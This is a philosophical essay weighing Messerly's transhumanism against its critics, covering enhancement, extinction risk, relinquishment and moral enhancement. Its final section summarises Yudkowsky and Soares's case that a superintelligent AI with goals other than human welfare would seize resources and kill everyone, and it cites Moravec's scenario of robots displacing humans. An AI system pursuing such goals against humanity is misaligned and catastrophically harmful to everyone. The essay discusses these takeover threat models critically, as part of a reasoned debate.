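Bostrom describes how enhanced and unenhanced people *should* treat each other, but Fukuyama also asks what rights the enhanced would claim. They might decide that full rights require more intelligence than ordinary humans have, much as humans have decided that full rights require more than chimpanzees have. Nicholas Agar had a similar fear, which Hughes (2026) summarizes in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. Agar thought that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that we would live under their rule even if they were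 kind. Hughes thinks this is a weak case against gradual and democratic enhancement but a strong one against creating alien machine minds.

Hughes is probably right about modest enhancements. A pill that kept people young without making them cleverer would not suddenly create a ruling species. But the transhumanist hopes Messerly describes include intellects as far above human genius as humans are above other primates. Humans have not treated other primates as equals, so Messerly needs some reason to expect better treatment for unenhanced people. Bostrom at least admits that discrimination could go in either direction and wants enhancements to be as widely available and affordable as possible.

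Fukuyama's final argument is for humility. He thinks our good and bad traits are so closely connected that without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, with results nobody can predict. Messerly replies that it is arrogant to think so highly of ourselves. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks humans are splendid, but Fukuyama is asking us to be humble about how much we know. If humans are as flawed as Messerly says, we should be more cautious about letting them redesign each other. Still, Fukuyama goes too far when he says that changing *any* key characteristic would unpredictably change others. Most of his examples are traits of temperament, such as aggression and jealousy. He adds that mortality helps our species survive and adapt, but he does not explain how, and he gives no reason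 to think someone whose arteries stopped aging would love her children less.

### McKibben on having enough

Of the three, McKibben is the least like the opponent Messerly describes. According to the Salon essay, he admits the appeal of a technological utopia but would not trade the smell of leaves and the fall colors for a godlike existence. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Enough* quotes him as saying that we need to survey this world "and proclaim it good. Good enough." He thinks the capacity for restraint is what sets humans apart.

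This is a good reason for McKibben to decline enhancement, but he needs more to ask others to decline it. His "enough" also includes a lot of technology. The novelist Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book warmly in The New York Review of Books, reports that he would allow plastic surgery, hormones and the screening of embryos for inherited disease, but not the addition of new genes. In 1803, when surgeons still operated without anesthesia, someone could have said that the technology of the time was enough. Messerly's appeal to precedent is strongest here, because what people regard as enough tends to rise with what they can have.

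McKibben also argues that engineered lives would lose meaning. A runner whose parents had bought her better lungs and a passion for running could not be sure that her victories were her own. In *Enough Already*, a hostile review in Reason, Ronald Bailey replies that climbers already use ropes and pitons without spoiling the experience, and that an enhanced climber would find harder climbs. He is right that challenges would remain, but McKibben is worried about where the ability and the drive come from. Gifted runners do not choose their lungs or temperaments now, so McKibben's argument depends on an important difference between getting genes by chance and having parents choose them.

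McKibben's objection to genetically engineering children concerns freedom. In *Enough*, he asks what parents will have done to a newborn when they have put into her cells "a purchased code" designed to change her. He also says that the engineered person is the one left with no choice at all. Bailey answers that nobody consents to their genes, and that few children would regret their parents' decision to spare them Alzheimer's disease. This seems right about disease but is less convincing about talents. A child born with perfect pitch by chance can take up football, but if her parents paid for it, they will probably expect her to play the violin. Parents already press music lessons on reluctant children, so the problem is one of degree, though a child can't give up her genes the way she can quit lessons.

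Messerly does not answer this argument in the Salon essay. He doesn't need to for the pill, which adults would take for themselves. But he would need an answer for his larger hope that humans will direct their own evolution, because that would involve many people born after others had made the choice.

### When refusing is costly

McKibben says that these technologies would "first rob parents of their liberty," before they limited anyone's children, because parents would have to compete. In Atwood's account of his view, each new generation of babies would need all the latest enhancements, and every child would soon be as out of date as last year's car. Kass makes the same point about sports and schools. A football lineman who refuses steroids risks serious injury if all the others take them, and if most children took memory drugs, parents who withheld them might seem neglectful. Fukuyama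 asks whether anyone could risk not following others who enhance themselves.

This is the critics' best argument against Messerly's position, because it starts from his own concern for individual freedom. When he predicts that the naysayers will get used to life extension, he does not distinguish people who come to like it from people who accept it only because they would be at a disadvantage without it.

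How much the argument matters depends on the enhancement. Suppose ten students compete for one scholarship and all take a drug that improves their test scores equally. Still only one can win, and all ten now have to pay for the drug and bear its side effects. Although each chose sensibly, together they are worse off unless their better memories are useful for something else. By contrast, an extra decade of life with one's grandchildren is worth having even if everyone else gets one too. Refusing the pill could still put someone at a disadvantage, since a 65-year-old with a failing memory would be competing for work with 65-year-olds who had the minds and bodies of people half their age.

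McKibben wants society to choose limits together, through politics. In *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, Goldin (2023), who describes himself as "a kind of bioconservative," also regards the choice of technologies as ultimately political. McKibben's examples of successful refusal are Ming China, which gave up its great ocean-going fleets, Tokugawa Japan, which gave up guns, and the Amish. Reason's reviewer makes the good point that despots made the first two decisions and their subjects had no say. He also thinks the Amish count against McKibben, because they reject technologies for themselves while their neighbors keep using them.

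The Amish show that refusal is possible, but they have a close community to support them, which a single parent in a competitive school district does not. A defender of Messerly could accept all this and still oppose a ban. Sports leagues test for steroids, and the law could forbid employers to require enhancement. Such rules would restrict some people's use of enhancements to protect other people's freedom to refuse them, and Messerly's principle that individuals should choose for themselves is not enough to decide where to strike that balance.

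### Suspicion about motives

Messerly's last reply in the Salon essay concerns the critics' motives. He writes that many arguments against immortality come from people "who profit from death." For instance, a church that promises immortality would lose business to anyone who could actually deliver it. He compares such opposition to tobacco companies' denials that smoking causes cancer. He also suggests that people whose worldview is built around death will resist giving it up, and quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce on how tenaciously people cling to their existing beliefs.

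Messerly offers these motives as reasons for suspicion and as part of the explanation for people's opposition, not as a refutation. Earlier in the essay, he says that the arguments must be judged on their merits. Treating the motives as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. A priest who fears for his income may still have a sound argument against immortality.

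Suspicion is reasonable when we have to take someone's word for something. If a tobacco company reports that its own unpublished studies found no link with cancer, its financial interest is a good reason not to believe it. But medical evidence showed that the companies were wrong, and their interests only helped explain why they denied it. Readers can judge the claims of Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben for themselves, because those claims don't depend on secret data. When Kass says that mortality makes us serious, for example, readers can check this against their own experience.

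The suspicion also fits these three critics poorly. Messerly gives no evidence that any of them profits from death. Kass says he is arguing from natural reason, apart from any question of life after death, and against his own "strong love of life" and his wish that no more of his loved ones should die. He could be deceiving himself, as people often do about death. But Messerly says he longs to live forever, which gives him at least as strong a motive to believe that death is bad and that technology might defeat it.

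## Risk, obligation and Messerly's doubts in 2026

Even if Messerly is right about death and human nature, the technologies he hopes for might be too dangerous to welcome. He concedes in the Salon essay that the same technologies that could one day defeat death also give us police robots and drones. But he thinks we could end up in a nightmare whatever we do, and that "there is no risk-free way to proceed."

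Knowing that every option carries some risk doesn't help anyone choose between them. Using a crosswalk and running across a highway blindfolded both carry some risk, for example. Messerly has to show that the risks of pursuing radical technologies compare well with the risks of holding back. He first tried to do so in March 2016, in his review of Michael Bess's *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*.

### Bess's caution and Messerly's gamble

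Bess, in *A Historian’s Take on the Future*, argues that society is dangerously unprepared for the changes ahead. He doesn't propose banning enhancement, because people would buy it on the black market or in more permissive countries. He recommends "chastened optimism," which means adopting enhancements slowly and judging each one by whether it helps people flourish. Flourishing includes security, dignity, autonomy and authenticity for individuals, and fairness and civic engagement for societies. A memory drug might therefore be good for personal fulfillment but bad for fairness if only the rich could buy it. Bess's list gives people criteria for judging such a drug, but not a way to weigh one criterion against another.

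Bess thinks it would be the height of folly to create posthumans "until we know a great deal more" about what they would be like, since they might harm others and their arrival might tear society apart. He is therefore asking for a delay, which more knowledge could end. He admits that an international moratorium would be hard to enforce, but he thinks arms control shows how it might work.

Messerly replies with an argument that goes well beyond the Salon essay:

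1. Without radical change, humanity will almost certainly die out.
2. Pursuing enhancement is no riskier than doing nothing or doing only a little.
3. So humanity has good reason to take even a huge gamble on radical enhancement.

Messerly mentions "many extinction scenarios" in support of the first premise but doesn't describe any or give a timescale. Over a billion years the premise is very plausible, since the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that leaves plenty of time to be careful. Over the next century or so, the premise is much gloomier than other people's estimates, which are alarming guesses but fall short of "almost certainly." In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the 2000 essay that Messerly later answered, Joy reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even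 chance of making it through. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* describes as a transhumanist, puts the odds that humanity will destroy itself in the next hundred years at about one in six.

The second premise depends on where the danger comes from. Stopping an asteroid requires telescopes and rockets but not posthumans. According to New Philosopher's *The saddest aspect of life right now is that science gathers knowledge*, we cause most of the 23 threats to human existence that Nick Bostrom lists. If technology is the main source of the danger, more powerful technology could easily make it worse.

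The philosopher Mark Walker tried to fill this gap in 2009. According to The New Atlantis's summary, he compares three courses. If things go on as they are, biotechnology will let more and more people do enormous harm. Giving up the dangerous knowledge would take implausibly draconian measures. Creating posthumans is also risky, but Walker thinks it is the least risky of the three, because posthumans probably wouldn't have much more capacity for evil than humans have or soon will have.

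Walker has a point that if ordinary people can already destroy civilization, cleverer people cannot do much worse. But creating some posthumans would not take the dangerous tools away from everyone else. It would make the world safer only if nearly everyone became posthuman, or if the posthumans were willing and able to protect the rest of us. Messerly would have to explain why we should expect either.

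### Testing the gamble with numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the argument works. They give the chance that humans or their descendants will still exist in a few centuries.

| Course | If the outlook is bleak | If the outlook is fair |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 5% | 80% |
| Gradual enhancement | 10% | 85% |
| Radical enhancement | 30% | 60% |

Messerly's conclusion holds if the outlook is bleak but not if it is fair, and he gives no evidence that it is bleak. In the bleak case, radical enhancement would probably end in disaster, but it would still offer three times the chance of survival that gradual enhancement does. In the fair case, it would lower the chance of survival by 25 percentage points.

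The table also leaves out Bess's option of waiting. Suppose that creating posthumans now would give a 60 percent chance of survival, and that fifty years of study would raise this to 80 percent. If the risk of extinction in the meantime is one in six per century, spread evenly, humanity has about a 91 percent chance of surviving the wait. This makes the overall chance 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73 percent, so waiting is better. If the risk is 95 percent per century, humanity has only a 22 percent chance of lasting the fifty years, and waiting reduces the overall chance to about 18 percent. On these assumptions, waiting is better whenever the risk of extinction over the coming century is below about 44 percent, so Messerly's argument for acting now works only if extinction is likely to come soon.

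He could answer that survival isn't all that matters, since he thinks Bess overestimates how good life is now and underestimates how good it could be. In the second column, radical enhancement would be the better bet if a posthuman future were worth about one and a half times as much as a human one. But by the same reasoning, if there is no limit to how good a posthuman life could be, as Messerly's ideal of full meaning suggests, even a one-in-a-million chance of such a life would seem to justify risking the lives of everyone now alive. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

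### What counts as survival

Messerly says transhumanists admit that the human species, as it is, "must die" for something better to replace it. First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009) makes fun of Walker's version of this idea, saying that apparently the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves. The joke is a little unfair, because a species can end without anyone dying. If everyone took an anti-aging pill and changed slowly over thousands of years, there might eventually be no humans left.

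But humanity could also give way to something better in a much nastier way. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares humans to the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama joined the continents, placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

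If the robots were wiser and happier than we are, both stories would end with something better than humanity, but only in the first would any of us be there to enjoy it. Suppose machines have replaced everyone in two out of three of the cases where radical enhancement "succeeds" in the bleak column. Then the chance that people survive falls from 30 to 10 percent, which is no better than gradual enhancement offers. In the Salon essay Messerly imagines our "mind children" pitying our short lives, but someone who wants to live longer has no obvious reason to find that consoling.

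Messerly's argument from freedom allows adults to take risks with their own lives, but a gamble with the species also endangers people who would refuse it. Joy's example is the first atomic test in 1945. The physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Edward Teller, who made the original calculation, said he was later able to rule out the danger entirely. Nobody asked the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive whether they accepted the risk. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them is equivalent, on average, to about seven thousand deaths.

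Messerly could reply that nobody has consented to the risks of staying human either. That is a good reason not to give every person a veto, but it doesn't justify letting a laboratory decide for everyone. Messerly doesn't say who should decide. Bess's moratorium would at least give governments time to debate that question.

### The morality pill

Many of the dangers come from what people do, so they might be reduced by *moral enhancement*, which means changing people biologically so that they are more likely to act well. Bess would reject a "morality pill" that made people more altruistic without completely overriding their free will. He thinks that intention is a large part of what makes an act moral and that the pill would interfere with people's intentions. He also thinks that free will is worth the harm people do with it, and that a world that gave it up would lose its moral meaning.

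Messerly thinks this is a very large price to pay for free will, which may be an illusion anyway. He says he wouldn't mind discarding moral meaning if a better world resulted, and he adds that he is no doubt revealing his utilitarian preferences. (Utilitarians judge actions by how much they improve everyone's well-being.)

He may be conceding too much. A woman who takes the pill and then visits a lonely neighbor still intends to help him. The pill makes that intention easier to form, but so would a good night's sleep or a kinder upbringing, and nobody thinks these take away the visit's moral meaning. Bess's objection is much stronger against a pill that left people no real ability to do otherwise, or one given to them without their knowledge.

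Messerly's position is harder to defend when someone refuses the pill. In the Salon essay he says we should respect people's choices. A utilitarian would respect them only as long as doing so made the world better, and a violent man's refusal might well make it worse. Messerly can doubt free will and still oppose coercion, since a person can be free from other people's interference even if physics determines everything she does. But he has to decide whether freedom or the better world comes first when they conflict, and he doesn't do so in his review.

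A voluntary pill would also do little to prevent extinction. The people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it, and one person with an engineered plague could do more damage than millions of people made kinder by the pill could repair. A compulsory pill might work better, but Messerly would have to give up the freedom of choice that made his case for the anti-aging pill so attractive.

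### What Messerly thinks people owe each other

The clearest obligation Messerly asserts is to respect people's choices about their own lives, including the choice to refuse treatment. He still held this view in a post about diet on 5 April 2026, telling readers who want their hot dogs and beer despite the health risks that he believes in personal autonomy, "so go ahead." Respecting a choice doesn't require pretending it is wise, and he sensibly warns them that modern medicine will probably keep them alive for a long time in poor health.

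Messerly doesn't defend his other claim, that scientific research is "clearly a better societal investment" than entertainment. This is less clear than he suggests, because much of the money spent on entertainment is private, and a government would have to tax people to spend it on research.

Messerly doesn't argue for other obligations, such as a duty to become posthuman or a duty of the present generation to make sure posthumans exist. Some transhumanists do make such claims. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, defends a moral imperative to pursue enhancement technologies while rejecting the idea of historical progress and taking a pessimistic view of the future. Messerly expresses some of the same pessimism in his review, but he concludes only that the gamble is justified, not that we must take it. He does write elsewhere that reducing our limits is the purpose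 of human life, but a purpose is not a duty if someone may ignore it without wronging anybody. He also doesn't say in the review what the people who took the gamble would owe to those it harmed.

### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who insisted he was no Luddite, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of extinction. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, could create products that copy themselves, so a single mistake might spread out of control. He also thought small groups could use these technologies without the large facilities or rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He therefore proposed *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

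Joy considered other options before settling on relinquishment. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind. Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, had suggested a defensive shield of tiny machines, but Joy feared that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. His model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that policing technologies with so many commercial uses would be much harder, and that inspections would require people to give up some of their privacy and trade secrets. He also applied the argument to Messerly's cause, warning against pursuing near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

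Messerly answered Joy in 2003 in *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, a paper whose subtitle describes Joy's view as "pessimistic futurism". Summing up his case on 29 March 2026, he said that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that he had argued against Joy's claim that we could and should stop AI. Several of Joy's other critics also thought relinquishment would fail. More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, argued that humanity would never agree to it. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, thought a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the work to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

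Merkle's argument is strong when a few people with a little equipment can do irreparable harm. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program. But a ban that some people break can still slow a technology, and the delay is useful if others use it to prepare defenses. The argument is also weaker where the work requires scarce equipment. Joy feared technologies that would need knowledge alone, whereas training the most powerful AI systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track more easily than knowledge. That could change as chips and methods improve.

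Even those who think a technology is inevitable can try to influence how it arrives. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, told Joy that development could not be stopped but also called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Messerly has moved in this direction. When a reader of his blog wrote in March 2026 that efforts to stop the nuclear arms race had failed, Messerly disagreed, saying that arms treaties and the ban on above-ground tests had been at least somewhat successful. People still know how to build a bomb, so the technology can't be undone, but the limits do some good. Bess had drawn the same lesson from arms control ten years earlier.

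The claim that nobody can stop the technology is also hard to reconcile with the gamble, because people can decide whether to gamble only if they are able to decline. If radical technology will come whatever we do, Messerly's comparison of the odds can't justify choosing it. He needs better odds than he gave if we can decline it.

### Doubts about superintelligence

In his post of 22 March 2026, Messerly discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in general ability, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current techniques. They reason that engineers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and that nobody understands those numbers well enough to choose the system's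 goals. A superintelligent system would therefore almost certainly want something other than human welfare. It would need the resources that keep us alive, and we could no more defeat it than we could beat a top chess program. We could not learn from the mistake, because there would be no second attempt.

Messerly found this "compelling," though he added that the future is extraordinarily hard to predict. He says he was an ardent transhumanist in his early years and still is "to some extent," but he wonders whether his optimism about AI was misplaced. He doesn't test the argument in any detail. Most of his account comes from an AI-generated summary and from Wikipedia. The only reason of his own that he gives for trusting the book is that AI companies have a financial interest in playing down the danger, while its authors do not. The authors do have a book to sell and an institute devoted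 to the problem, but the companies have far more money at stake.

Others are less persuaded. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's evidence a "daisy chain of thought experiments." Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the case is still open. One of Messerly's readers also doubted that machines could kill everyone, since they depend on a vast supply chain and a few million people could survive as hunter-gatherers. Messerly thought this sounded reasonable but said he wasn't enough of an expert to have an opinion. A week later, in the post about diet, he endorsed Bertrand Russell's rule that when experts disagree, a layperson cannot regard any opinion as certain. That is a good rule for the dangers of AI, and also a good reason for him to give up his 2016 claim that we will "almost certainly" go extinct without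 enhancement.

His new doubt affects the claim that pursuing enhancement is no riskier than holding back, but not the case for letting people take an anti-aging pill. Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about superintelligent machines, and an anti-aging pill doesn't require one unless researchers turn out to need one to discover the drug. But Bess's book counts AI among the enhancement technologies, alongside drugs and genetics, and Messerly defended radical enhancement without separating them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, pursuing enhancement that includes superintelligence means almost certain death, and no outlook is bleak enough to justify that risk.

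But Messerly also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the chance that superintelligent AI wipes us out at 10 to 20 percent. If humanity were almost certain to die out otherwise, and superintelligence could prevent it, an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival would be an excellent gamble, and the 2016 argument would still stand. Messerly would have to choose between these estimates, or at least say how much weight he gives each, before he could tell whether his optimism was misplaced.

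He has retreated furthest on what might replace us. In 2016 he wrote that our species must die so that something better could take its place. By 29 March 2026 he was no longer sure that "these children of our minds" would improve on us, and he was worried about his own children and grandchildren.
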